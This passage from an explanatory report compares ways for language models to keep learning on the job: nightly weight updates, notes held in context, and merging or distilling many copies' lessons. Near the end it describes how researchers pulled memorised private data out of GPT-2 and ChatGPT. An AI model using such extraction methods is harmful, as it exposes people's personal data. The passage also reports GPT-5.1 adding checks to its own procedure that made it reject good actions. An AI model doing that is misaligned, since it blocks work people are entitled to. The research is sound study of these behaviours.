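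That last figure is less impressive than it looks. SDFT stayed at about 50% on past years, so it apparently predicted the future better than the years it had already studied. Each year had only 50 test reports, and towards the end of the series only one future year was left to test. With so few reports, chance alone typically moves the score by about seven points. Cartridges' steadier 55% to 58% on both past and future years is modest but more believable.

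#### Work that builds on itself

The last test used chains of tasks in web applications, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. The researchers tested only two ways of learning on these chains. A playbook written by ACE raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B couldn't complete any chain of three or more steps on its own, but after fine-tuning on a larger model's successful attempts, it completed 40% of the three-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step ones.

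These gains from experience are real, but they are little evidence about forgetting, because Qwen3-8B learned from a prepared collection of another model's successes and the researchers didn't check whether it had forgotten anything.

No method did well at every kind of change. SDFT was best at accumulating unrelated skills, while GRPO was better at replacing facts but worse when the scores were noisy. A real job has all of these at once: the wholesaler's copy would have to learn new suppliers' habits, drop old accounting rules and ignore a bookkeeper's occasional mistake. A developer would probably need more than one method to teach it all three.

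### A year of nightly updates

The main weakness of this evidence is that none of the experiments put a leading model through a long series of updates. The sparse memory model had 1.3 billion weights. The self-distillation experiments used models of up to 14 billion weights and taught three skills in a row. The Berkeley comparison used an eight-billion-weight model and at most six stages of about 16 updates each, or fewer than 100 updates in total, while O'Neill reports trouble after several hundred. The trends with size are encouraging, but in 2025 Shenfeld and colleagues described the link between KL and forgetting as unknown for the largest models.

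A better test would take a model of that size and update it every night for a year on records of real work. The developer would fix the method and the amount of replay in advance, because otherwise a team of engineers could keep rescuing the model by hand. At intervals, it would check four things:

- old abilities, including rare ones that the replayed examples don't cover;
- lessons from each earlier month;
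- facts that had changed during the year, where the model should give the new answer;
- how many examples the model needs to learn a fresh task, compared with how many it needed at the start.

The most important comparison is between the nightly model and a second model that starts from the same checkpoint but trains once on the whole year's records, shuffled together with older material, so it never has to learn one day's work after another. If the nightly model matched it, forgetting would no longer be a serious objection to Kokotajlo's plan. If the nightly model fell further behind each month, developers would have to keep retraining from an older checkpoint, which is closer to what they do now.

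The test has to run for many nights because a loss as small as a tenth of one percent a night can't be distinguished from chance after only one. On an exam of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that normally gets 90% right will vary by about a point by chance. After a hundred nights of such losses, its score would have fallen by about nine points, which would be clear on the same exam.

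## How much learning in context can replace learning in weights

Leaving the learning to contexts and notes, as Lambert and Mowshowitz recommend, is appealing in large part because a developer who never changes a model's weights can't damage them. It also means the model has to learn everything about its job from text.

### How a fixed model learns from its context

For each token in its context, a language model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The value holds information that the token can pass on to later ones. To set how much each earlier token contributes, the model compares the current token's query, q, with the keys, k, of all the tokens so far:

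share of token i = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ)

It then adds up the values, weighting each by its share. Researchers call this attention, and a large model repeats it many times for every token.

Suppose the wholesaler's copy reaches a freight line and, for simplicity, that each remark in its context is one token. The bookkeeper's correction scores 3 against the current query, and three other remarks score 0. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, the correction gets 20/23 of the attention, or 87%. The copy now chooses a different code, although its weights haven't changed. Models learn to use context this way in pre-training, because names, formats and rules recur within a document, so a model that uses earlier text predicts the rest better.

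With 300 other remarks instead of three, the correction's share would fall to 6%. A trained model can separate relevant text from irrelevant text more sharply than this, but this dilution probably helps explain why accuracy declines as a context fills.

This process doesn't change the weights. The keys and values are intermediate results that the software keeps in memory while it needs them and then discards. If the software loads the same text the next day, the model computes them again and regains what it learned from the text.

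A summary brings back less because the model can't attend to anything it leaves out, and whoever writes it has to choose what to keep before knowing what later work will need. *Learning on the Job* cites an experiment by Zahn and Chana in which condensing the context lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped some of the rules the model was supposed to follow. If every summary lost 60% of the remaining facts, 16% would survive two summaries and about 6% three.

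### What it costs to share notes

Stored notes outlast the session and also let copies of a model pool their experience. A company can copy a file of lessons to every instance within seconds, without training or merging weights. Spark, the memory system in *Learning on the Job*, stores lessons on one server, so whatever one agent writes is available to every other connected agent.

The drawback is that each copy has to read the notes every time. Suppose a developer gives all copies 200,000 tokens of notes, which is a fifth of the largest context windows, and the copies work through a million sessions:

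200,000 × 1,000,000 = 200 billion tokens

Caching reduces the bill. The software can save the keys and values it computed for the notes and load them into the next session instead of recomputing them. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the million sessions cost as much as 20 billion fresh tokens. The notes still cost something, because every new token has to be compared with all 200,000 keys, and the saved keys and values take up memory that could serve other customers.

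Training requires most of its computation up front. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it. Training on the notes a thousand times would therefore take as much computation as reading 600 million tokens. Copies that read the notes in every session would exceed that total after 3,000 sessions without caching, or 30,000 with it. This leaves out the computation needed to prepare the training material and test the new weights, but over a million sessions the savings would easily cover both.

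At 250 sessions a year, however, the wholesaler's copy would take twelve years to reach 3,000, so a lesson that only one firm uses is cheaper to keep in notes. The case for weights is strongest for lessons that a great many copies need, which are also the ones most worth pooling.

A developer can also have each copy look up only the notes that seem relevant. Reading 2,000 tokens per session instead of 200,000 would cut the total to 2 billion tokens, but the copy would depend on the software finding the right notes.

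### Measuring what experience adds

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a model learned from the earlier ones, since it may have been good at them all along. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice. In one run it kept its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it started each problem fresh. The difference is the gain. To compare tasks with different scoring, they divided it by the most the system could have gained:

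gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

In one of the six tasks, the system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the fraction of those 15 it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries when starting fresh and 6 with experience, its score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The maximum score is 1, so it has gained 0.4 out of a possible 0.8, or 50%. Halfway through the task, the tables get new names and some columns get new formats, so the system also has to discard lessons that no longer hold.

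The other tasks are fixing issues in one codebase, tracking radio transmitters that go silent for long periods, estimating patient survival across clinical studies, forecasting furniture sales, and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Two or three specialists reviewed each task.

The simplest method keeps the whole history in the context. In the notepad method, the model maintains its own notes, which the software inserts at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE is the playbook method from the Berkeley comparison. Claude Code and Codex condense the history when it grows too long.

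| Model | Method | Gain, June 2026 | Gain, November leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 25.4% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 20.1% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | 15.6% |
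| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole history | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole history | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history | 6.2% | 3.6% |

The results from Asawa and colleagues suggest that dedicated memory systems gave no reliable advantage over plain context. Their own conclusion, that plain context beats these systems, is a little too strong. It did for Sonnet 4.6, but GPT-5.4 gained as much with Mem0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are also wide, at about nine points either way for GPT-5.4 with its whole history. Some memory systems also cost much more. A full run with ACE cost $63, compared with $18 for the same model with its whole history.

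The tasks favoured plain context, because each has between 12 and 120 problems and most of the history could stay in the prompt. Memory systems are meant for much longer jobs. Claude Code condenses long histories and still came within a couple of points of the top score in June, which is encouraging for those jobs. With Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 gained 65% on sales forecasting and 44% on the database task, more than any model gained on those tasks with its whole history.

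The 25.4% gain is hard to judge because 100% may be impossible. A perfect score on the database would require answering every question, including the first, without exploring. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, which hosts the leaderboard, mentions work on a human baseline but gives no human score. The way the systems failed is better evidence of a real weakness. They often stuck to mistaken early conclusions after feedback showed their answers were wrong, and none learned much from the clinical studies.

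In late November the leaderboard still listed only these twelve systems. Snorkel AI reports results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks but not on this one, so the leaderboard doesn't show how well the newest models learn. A more capable model won't necessarily gain more. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic sells Opus as the stronger model. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any method that updates weights, so their results can't show whether training would have done better.

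*CL-bench*, a similarly named test whose scores Epoch AI republishes, is narrower. It measures whether a model can apply new knowledge supplied in its context, not whether it can gather that knowledge from its own work.

### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, each an assignment for the same professional role. In one task, a team makes chips from an old version of an open-source design. The agent reviews later fixes to the design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old version, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. Later levels reuse findings from earlier ones.

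The researchers tested eleven models, all with fixed weights:

- Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5;
- GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna;
- Gemini 3.7 Flash;
- five Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM 5.3, Hy3 and Doubao-Seed-Evolving.

The agents could carry notes and skills from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels with one try at each. When it could revise a failed submission once after learning which part was wrong, it passed 47.7%, and it finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

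The scoring makes Opus 5's 47.7% look worse than it is. An agent that fails a level can't attempt the rest of that task, and the levels it misses count as failures. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 attempted 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286, or 76% of those. To pass a level, it had to satisfy every item on a checklist, and the checklists averaged 27 items.

The researchers acknowledge a larger problem: they had no comparison run in which the agent's notes were wiped before each task. An agent could pass a later level because it remembered a lesson or simply because it was good at the work. The exam shows that agents with fixed weights often fail to complete a series of related assignments, but it can't show how much their notes helped or whether training would have helped more.

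The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models and a chance to revise, a program called Hermes-Agent passed 28% of the levels on average, while OpenClaw passed 17%. Some of what looks like a limit of fixed weights may therefore be due to today's note-keeping software.

### Learning from verdicts and corrections

*Learning on the Job* does compare results with and without memory. An agent served simulated bank customers and had to find the bank's policies in about 700 documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times, and after every attempt it could write a short rule saying what to do in that situation. In one version, it learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

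| Model | No memory | Verdict only | Verdict and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | Not tested | 39.7% |

These improvements are substantial even though the averages include the first attempts, when the agent had no notes about the task. By the fourth attempt, Sonnet 5 with corrections solved 48 of the 97 tasks, up from 26 on its first.

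The Memory Company, which ran the study, makes the memory system it tested. The setup also suited notes unusually well, because the same tasks were repeated and the feedback was always right. The researchers reply that the agent had to do more than store answers, since each conversation with a customer went differently and it had to recognise when a rule applied. That seems fair, but the rules helped very little with other tasks. When the agent first attempted a late task, its memory held lessons from most of the others, yet first attempts went about as well as they did without memory. The researchers think this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. So the study shows that notes work for situations that recur, but leaves open whether they make an agent better at its job more broadly.

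It also provides the most direct evidence that notes can be shared. Mistral Large solved 28.9% of the tasks with Sonnet 5's notes, far more than with its own. Mistral Large's notes raised Sonnet 5's score from 24.8% to 31.4%, even though Mistral Large is a much weaker model. Notes can therefore transfer lessons between different companies' models, whereas averaging weight changes only works between copies of the same model.

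### Context and weights on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares keeping notes with training the weights, which none of the tests above does. It used Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of office-style apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The researchers scored sixteen attempts at each task before letting the model learn from any of them, so a better score had to come from what it had learned on earlier tasks.

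Learning in context meant putting the model's past attempts back into its context word for word. The best policy kept only successful attempts and stopped adding them when the space was full. Learning in weights meant training an adapter with either GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, or SDPO, a form of self-distillation.

| What changed | Code | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
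| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weights, with SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Weights, with GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Context and SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Putting the model's past attempts in its context, without training, added 20.6 points, while the better training method added 8.2. When the model already had those attempts in its context, GRPO added only 2.2 more points.

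Mirtaheri and colleagues found that when the model had past attempts to read, it stopped looking up the same documentation over and over. On the apps, these lookups fell almost to zero. Training with GRPO hardly changed how often the model looked things up. This makes sense, because a model can easily copy a file's location or a command's name from a page, but memorises it slowly when trained on a handful of successes.

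Context also led the model to submit answers on the database increasingly often without running a single query to check them. Adding GRPO restored the checking. In one of the app tasks, the model had to request each roommate's share of an electricity bill. With context alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and rarely checked the requests it had sent. With GRPO as well, it checked much more often and succeeded in all 16. That was only one task, but it suggests that it makes sense to keep the facts of a workplace in notes and train the model to use them better.

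However, three of the settings had only 21 or 22 tasks, which gave training little time to work. The database setting had 44, and it was the only one where GRPO alone did as well as the best context policy. One setting isn't enough to establish a trend, but the result is what one would expect if learning in weights needs more experience to catch up with learning in context. A nine-billion-weight model may also use its context less well than the leading models do, so context could have an even larger advantage for them.

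### A task on which weights won

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *CLaaS*, using Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, on a single kind of task. The model had to follow a set of rules while a second model tried to make it break them and adjusted its tactics based on what worked. Across 100 scenarios, the system trained an adapter in the background and loaded the updated weights into the running model.

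| Method | Rules kept |
|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% |
| Context | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++) | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation (SDPO) | 75.2% |

The trained model also forgot less. With self-distillation, its success on earlier scenarios fell 4.2 points from its best, compared with 8.9 points for the version that learned in context.

One reason for the difference is that the teams put different things in the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues showed the model complete examples of its own successful work. Fallah and colleagues showed the model its opponent's messages and feedback on its performance but left out its own earlier replies, so it could see that it had succeeded but not how. They also limited the prompt to 20,000 tokens and dropped the oldest feedback first. A fuller context might have narrowed the gap, though probably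 not by fifty points.

The two tasks also required different kinds of learning. A model working in a code repository benefits from knowing where things are, and it can reuse those facts on the next task. In the contest over rules, each scenario brought a new combination of rules, so the model had little to look up. It needed a steadier habit of obeying its instructions under pressure. Patel's saxophone student has a similar problem, since knowing what to do isn't enough.

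Self-distillation did best in one study and worse than no learning in the other, so the training method also has to suit the task. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that their teacher, which had extra information in its context, could skip steps the student still needed to take. Skipping steps matters on a database, where the model has to explore before it can answer, but it would matter much less in a conversation, where the model only has to write a suitable reply.

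Reusing experience also made a large difference. Self-distillation reached 45% when each experience was available for only one update, and 75% when it was available for up to fifty. Fallah and colleagues' result is a counterexample to the idea that learning in context always works better than learning in weights. But they tested their own system on one task, so the result is little evidence of how often learning in weights would work better in ordinary jobs.

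### When notes do damage

Keeping the weights fixed prevents one kind of forgetting, but a model's notes can still make it worse at old tasks. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, which kept written strategies for mathematics problems. After the models added notes on a new branch of mathematics, their average score on older branches fell from 83.9% to 81.6%. When the software protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, the score was 83.3%.

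A drop of 2.3 points is small, and on tests of 200 problems each, some of it could be chance. The mechanism is easier to see in another of their experiments, where the software could store only 30 skills and removed the least used to make room. As the models moved from geometry to number theory, new skills replaced the geometry ones. Protecting useful skills from removal resembles how elastic weight consolidation protects important weights.

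The larger losses came when GPT-5.1 rewrote its own working procedure to handle difficult customer-service cases. It kept adding checks, some of which made it reject good actions. It then solved 41.8% of the simple cases, compared with 52.8% when Yu and colleagues had it preserve the main features of the original procedure.

A note can also do harm without displacing anything, if a copy applies it to the wrong work. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, had Qwen3-Coder-Next repair faulty programs of nine kinds and write short notes about what it learned. In eight runs, the only note that passed their checks was about errors at the boundaries of a range. It raised the score on those errors by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the model read the same note for every task, its scores on four other kinds of error fell by 0.12 to 0.46.

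| Use of notes | Average score |
|---|---|
| No notes | 0.775 |
| One note for every kind of task | 0.713 |
| The same note, only for the kind of task it came from | 0.816 |

Sharing the note across all tasks lowered the overall score in six of the eight runs, but limiting it to its own kind of task never lowered the score. In longer experiments with 27 runs, the model built up 63 notes this way, none of which caused an immediate loss.

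In those experiments, the software was given the type of each task. When it had to infer the type itself, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810, still above the 0.793 the model achieved without notes. Deliberately giving the model the wrong note was worse than giving it none. The problem may shrink with better models. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 0.91 with shared notes, separate notes or no notes, but it accepted only one or two notes, so little could go wrong.

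Cheng and colleagues' result suggests that pooling notes is risky, since one firm's freight rule could mislead a copy of the model at another firm. Pooling rules in weights carries the same risk, but a bad note is much easier to fix than a bad rule in the weights. Deleting the note restores the model's earlier behaviour, because the weights never changed.

### What would show that notes are enough

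The most important figure is how much training adds for a copy that already has good notes. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured a gain of 2.2 points, using a small model and a few dozen tasks in each setting. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for a leading model after months in one job.

Patel's video editing would be a good test, because he can't fully explain what he wants. A developer could give six months of his drafts, cuts and corrections to two versions of the same leading model. One would keep its weights fixed and turn the material into notes, and the other would have the same notes and also train on the material. A third version would get neither the material nor the notes. All three would then edit new episodes, and Patel would rate the results without knowing which version made them.

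If the trained version did no better than the one with notes, and both clearly beat the fresh one, notes would be enough for that job. The test needs the fresh version because two versions that had learned nothing would also tie. If the trained version stayed ahead even against the best notes anyone could write, Patel would be right that some experience has to go into the weights. Coding the wholesaler's invoices would be too easy a test, because the bookkeeper can state most of her rules in a sentence each.

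## Whether lessons from many copies fit into one set of weights

If Patel is right that some experience has to go into the weights, and every copy could learn from its own work without forgetting much, the wholesaler's copy would get better at the wholesaler's job. Other customers would gain nothing until a developer combined that copy's lessons with those of thousands of others.

### Train centrally, merge, or keep lessons apart

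The most direct method is to collect the records from every copy and train one model on all of them, as Cursor does. The developer can then discard bad records, mix in older material and notice when two firms want opposite things. Developers already train models this way, so it almost certainly can work. But the records have to leave the firms that own them, and reinforcement learning also needs an environment for the model to practise in. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) calls joint reinforcement learning on many tasks impractical in real applications because the developer would have to run an environment and a scoring system for every task at once.

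A developer could instead let the copies update their weights separately and then merge the changes, which is the kind of averaging Hinton has in mind. The records can stay where they are. Teams can train in parallel, and if one team's training goes wrong, the others don't have to start again.

The last option is to keep a separate adapter for each customer and share nothing between them. Engram, a start-up, trains adapters for individual teams. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram co-founder Jessy Lin says that much of what people want a model to learn is either private or in conflict with what others want. She imagines everybody having their own model. Her co-founder Dan Biderman says such a model can answer in 100 tokens what the best general model would spend 100,000 tokens working out, though he is selling the product and probably chose a favourable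 example. Separate adapters avoid conflicts between customers, and a developer can delete one when a customer leaves. But other firms' copies don't benefit from what one customer's copy learns, so this option lacks the advantage that Hinton and Patel describe.

### Two copies with a lesson each

The two-weight model used earlier to explain forgetting also shows what can go wrong in a merge. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and two copies start with weights (1, 1). Copy 1 learns that the input (1, 0) should give 3, so its weights become (3, 1). Copy 2 learns that the input (0, 1) should give −1, so its weights become (1, −1).

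The average of the two is (2, 0). That model answers 2 to the first input, halfway between the old answer and the right one, and 0 to the second, which is also halfway. It has kept half of each lesson. The developer could instead add both changes to the starting weights:

(1, 1) + (2, 0) + (0, −2) = (3, −1)

This model gets both inputs right, because the two copies changed different weights. In general, with θ₀ for the starting weights, τₖ for the change that copy k made, and K copies,

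merged weights = θ₀ + c (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_K)

Averaging sets c to 1/K, and adding sets it to 1. If a thousand copies each learned something different, averaging would keep only a thousandth of each lesson. Adding overshoots when copies learn the same thing. If two copies had both learned that (1, 0) should give 3, adding their changes would produce the weights (5, 1), and the model would answer 5. So averaging suits lessons that every copy learned and adding suits lessons that only one copy learned, but a day's work at thousands of firms would produce both kinds, mixed together in the same weights.

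Neither method helps if two firms want different answers to the same input. Suppose one firm needs (1, 0) to give 3 and another needs it to give −1. No value of w₁ does both, and the average, 1, is wrong by 2 for each firm. The model needs an input that identifies the firm, such as a third input that is 1 for the first firm and 0 for the second. With w₁ = −1 and w₃ = 4, the model then answers −1 + 4 = 3 for the first firm and −1 for the second.

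A language model can get the same information from a line in its context that names the firm. But whoever writes that line could just as easily add the firm's freight rule, and then training it into the weights would be unnecessary.

### Averaging after every small step

In ordinary training, groups of machines average their corrections at every step, and the dilution does no lasting harm because they continue from the averaged weights. From the average of (2, 0), copy 1's answer is still too low, so it moves to (3, 0), while copy 2 moves to (2, −1). The new average is (2.5, −0.5). Each round halves the remaining error, so after ten rounds the model is at about (2.998, −0.998). With a thousand copies each teaching an unrelated lesson, each round would remove only a thousandth of the error. Halving the error would take about 690 rounds, which isn't many steps for a training run.

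More rounds of averaging don't resolve a conflict. If one firm's training moves w₁ from 1 towards 3 and the other's moves it the same distance towards −1, the average stays at 1.

Frequent averaging also keeps the copies close together, which seems to make them easier to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) compared image models after 256 and 2,048 steps of fine-tuning. The longer training made them slightly better at their own tasks, with 90.0% accuracy instead of 88.4%. Yet with three common merging methods, the merged model was about 3% more accurate when the original models had stopped at 256 steps. A nightly merge should therefore lose less accuracy than a yearly one. But each firm's copy has to keep its records and take part in every round, so the scheme differs from central training mainly in where the records are.

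### Experiments with merged models

Researchers usually study merging with specialists, which are copies of one model trained for different skills. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merging with joint training on the same tasks. McClendon trained one copy of an eight-billion-weight model on easy tasks in a set of simulated apps, another on harder tasks, and a third on both. The original model completed 6.6% of 168 test tasks, and the jointly trained one completed 16.1%. Two ways of merging the specialists gave 14.3% and 15.5%, so the better merge completed one task fewer than the jointly trained model.

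The specialists' weight changes were almost perpendicular, at about 84 degrees, so merging them was a bit like combining the two copies that changed different weights. On a finer score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, though, the jointly trained model got 0.54 and the merges about 0.45. McClendon warns against reading that as a loss of ability, because the harder-task specialist also beat the merges on the finer score but completed fewer whole tasks than they did. With one training run per model and so few tasks, there could also be a real difference of several points despite the tie he found.

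Other teams measured how much of the specialists' improvement a combined model keeps:

recovery = (combined model's score − starting score) / (specialists' score − starting score)

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) used four models with 1.7 billion to 8 billion weights and two sets of specialists. One set covered mathematics, following instructions and database work. The other covered multi-step tasks: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and database queries. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined five specialists in tasks that mix images and text, such as reading documents and operating software. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists that the video company Kuaishou had trained much more heavily, starting from a model with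 35 billion weights.

| Study | Specialists | Recovery from merging | Recovery after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Three unlike skills | 97% | 97% |
| Xie and colleagues | Three similar skills | 88% | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues | Five, images and text | 74% | 91% |
| Liang and colleagues | Six, heavily trained | 42% | 97% |

The last column is for distillation that works like self-distillation, except that each specialist is the teacher in its own subject. Chang et al. and Liang et al. both started this training from the merged model.

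Liang and colleagues attribute the low figure for merging to how far their specialists had drifted from the shared starting model. Most studies train specialists with reinforcement learning alone, which keeps them close to their starting point, but these specialists had also been through large-scale supervised fine-tuning. A plain average of their weights recovered only 24% of the improvement and was worse than the starting model at general reasoning and at business tasks that required tools. Copies that learn separately for months might well drift in the same way.

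Similar skills merged less well than dissimilar ones, perhaps because they rely on the same weights. Larger models merged skills better, just as they forget less. The largest model that Xie and colleagues tested recovered 99% of the specialists' gains, while the smallest recovered 87%.

#### When merging fails

Merging specialist models can produce a model far worse than the one they started from. This happened in seven of the 22 combinations that Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tried in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. In one, a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist each scored above 80% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but the model made by averaging their weights scored 22%.

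Lee and colleagues can often predict a collapse before building the merged model. For each weight, they calculate the variance of the specialists' changes. In the two-weight example, the copies changed the first weight by 2 and by 0, so the variance is 1. If both had changed it by 2, the variance would be 0. Using a score based on this variance, they flagged five of the seven bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones, then correctly predicted 12 of 14 further cases. When they trained two specialists for longer, the score grew roughly with the square root of the amount of text, so four times as much separate training would roughly double it.

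Their repair removes the parts of the averaged change that are small compared with the disagreement. It brought the arithmetic score back up to 81%. But on a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30%, compared with the mathematics specialist's 54%, so much of what the specialist had learned was lost.

Deployed copies would also produce a less orderly mix of weight changes than specialists that one team trained for clearly separate skills. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tests a mix closer to that. For each of four models, it merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions without checking whether their aims were compatible. Of six methods, only the simplest, which adds up the weight changes, reliably improved on the original model, generally by less than 1% across 16 tests. This was a hard test because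 nobody had made those versions to improve general ability, but it still suggests that a developer can't expect much from merging whatever weight changes happen to exist.

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), most of the benefit of merging came from the first five or six specialists, and each one after that added less. Testing skills separately can make merging look better than it is. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gains from many methods shrink when a task requires several of the merged skills together. Jobs often require this, as when a copy has to apply an accounting rule to an invoice in French.

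#### Distilling many specialists into one

Distillation looks more promising, and developers already use it in their main models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained more than ten specialists and then one student, which minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ KL(π, πᵢ)

Here π stands for the student's probabilities, πᵢ for those of specialist i, and wᵢ for how much that specialist counts. DeepSeek chose this method partly to avoid the losses that merging often causes. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a programming model built in a similar way, says that putting many specialisms into one set of weights still lowers performance slightly, because the skills interfere with each other and the model has limited capacity.

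Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of distillation works best. Xie and colleagues found that a student that copied its specialists' successful answers did about as well as one that wrote its own, with about a fifteenth of the computation or less. When Liang and colleagues tried copying, it recovered only 11% of the specialists' gains. But they used the same step size for every method, and Xie and colleagues found that copying needs steps about five times as large. The 11% figure is therefore probably lower than copying can achieve, though copying may still work worse with specialists that have drifted far.

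In his December 2025 post, Patel describes a similar suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would distil it in batches. DeepSeek's model is decent evidence that this could work for about ten specialists. Nobody has shown that it works for thousands, but a developer might not need that many. It could train one specialist on the records of all the copies that do bookkeeping and another on the records of those that do hospital administration, then distil a few dozen such specialists into the next release. The bookkeeping specialist would still have to handle firms that treat freight differently.

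### Which lessons are worth sharing

In the same post, Patel says people underrate how many skills are specific to a company or a situation. A worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and context, and that differ from person to person and from day to day. He grants that common tools are worth teaching once for everyone, but says that no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one job.

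A reader of Patel's post replied that tens of thousands of copies could make up for slow learning by gathering data together, and could learn a job faster than a person. The reader made an exception for skills such as winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies to a thousand different wars. The wholesaler's freight rule is a more ordinary exception.

In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam suggests sorting lessons by whom they apply to. Karanam co-founded Trajectory, which sells software for training models on their use. If calls to a tool keep failing, that affects everyone, so he would put the lesson in the model. If one user never wants the agent to delegate work to a second agent, he would put that in the user's context. He expects other lessons to apply to one organisation, or to one of its customers. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) splits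 stored notes in a similar way, with agents sharing procedures between users but keeping each user's preferences separate.

Some of the wholesaler's lessons could also help other firms. For example, one supplier always lists freight on the second page, and every other customer of that supplier could use that fact. Even conflicting rules can teach something general. From a thousand firms that book freight in different ways, a model could learn that the practice varies and that it should ask each new firm about it on the first day.

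So Patel is right that a shared model won't have learned each firm's ways when it is first deployed there, but it could get much better at learning them. Neither he nor his critics quantify how much of a job is general. A developer could estimate this by training a model on the records of 99 similar firms and testing it at the hundredth. Any improvement over the old model would come from general lessons. The developer could then train an adapter on the hundredth firm's own records, and whatever that added would be mostly local.

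### What firms allow and what models repeat

Developers can pool only the data they are allowed to use. In March 2023 OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, and it later applied the same default to its business versions of ChatGPT. It can train on conversations in the consumer version unless the user opts out. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, but the change didn't apply to business customers. Under terms like these, a developer can't train on the wholesaler's invoices unless the firm agrees. A model would learn the most about jobs from business records, which are harder for developers to get than consumers' private chats.

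Businesses have good reason to be careful, because language models can reproduce their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate a large amount of text and picked out 1,800 suspicious samples. They confirmed that 604 contained passages copied from its training data, including one person's name, phone number and address. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, and for about $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. Related work found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to reproduce passages repeated in their training data. Replay repeats old examples, which could protect a model's abilities but also make leaks more likely.

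Even if a firm keeps its records and sends only weight changes, those changes can reveal information about the records. In the two-weight model, training on one example changes the weights in proportion to the input, so anyone who sees copy 1's change, (2, 0), can tell that its input pointed in the direction (1, 0). Records are much harder to recover from a change based on thousands of them, especially after a developer has combined that change with changes from other firms.

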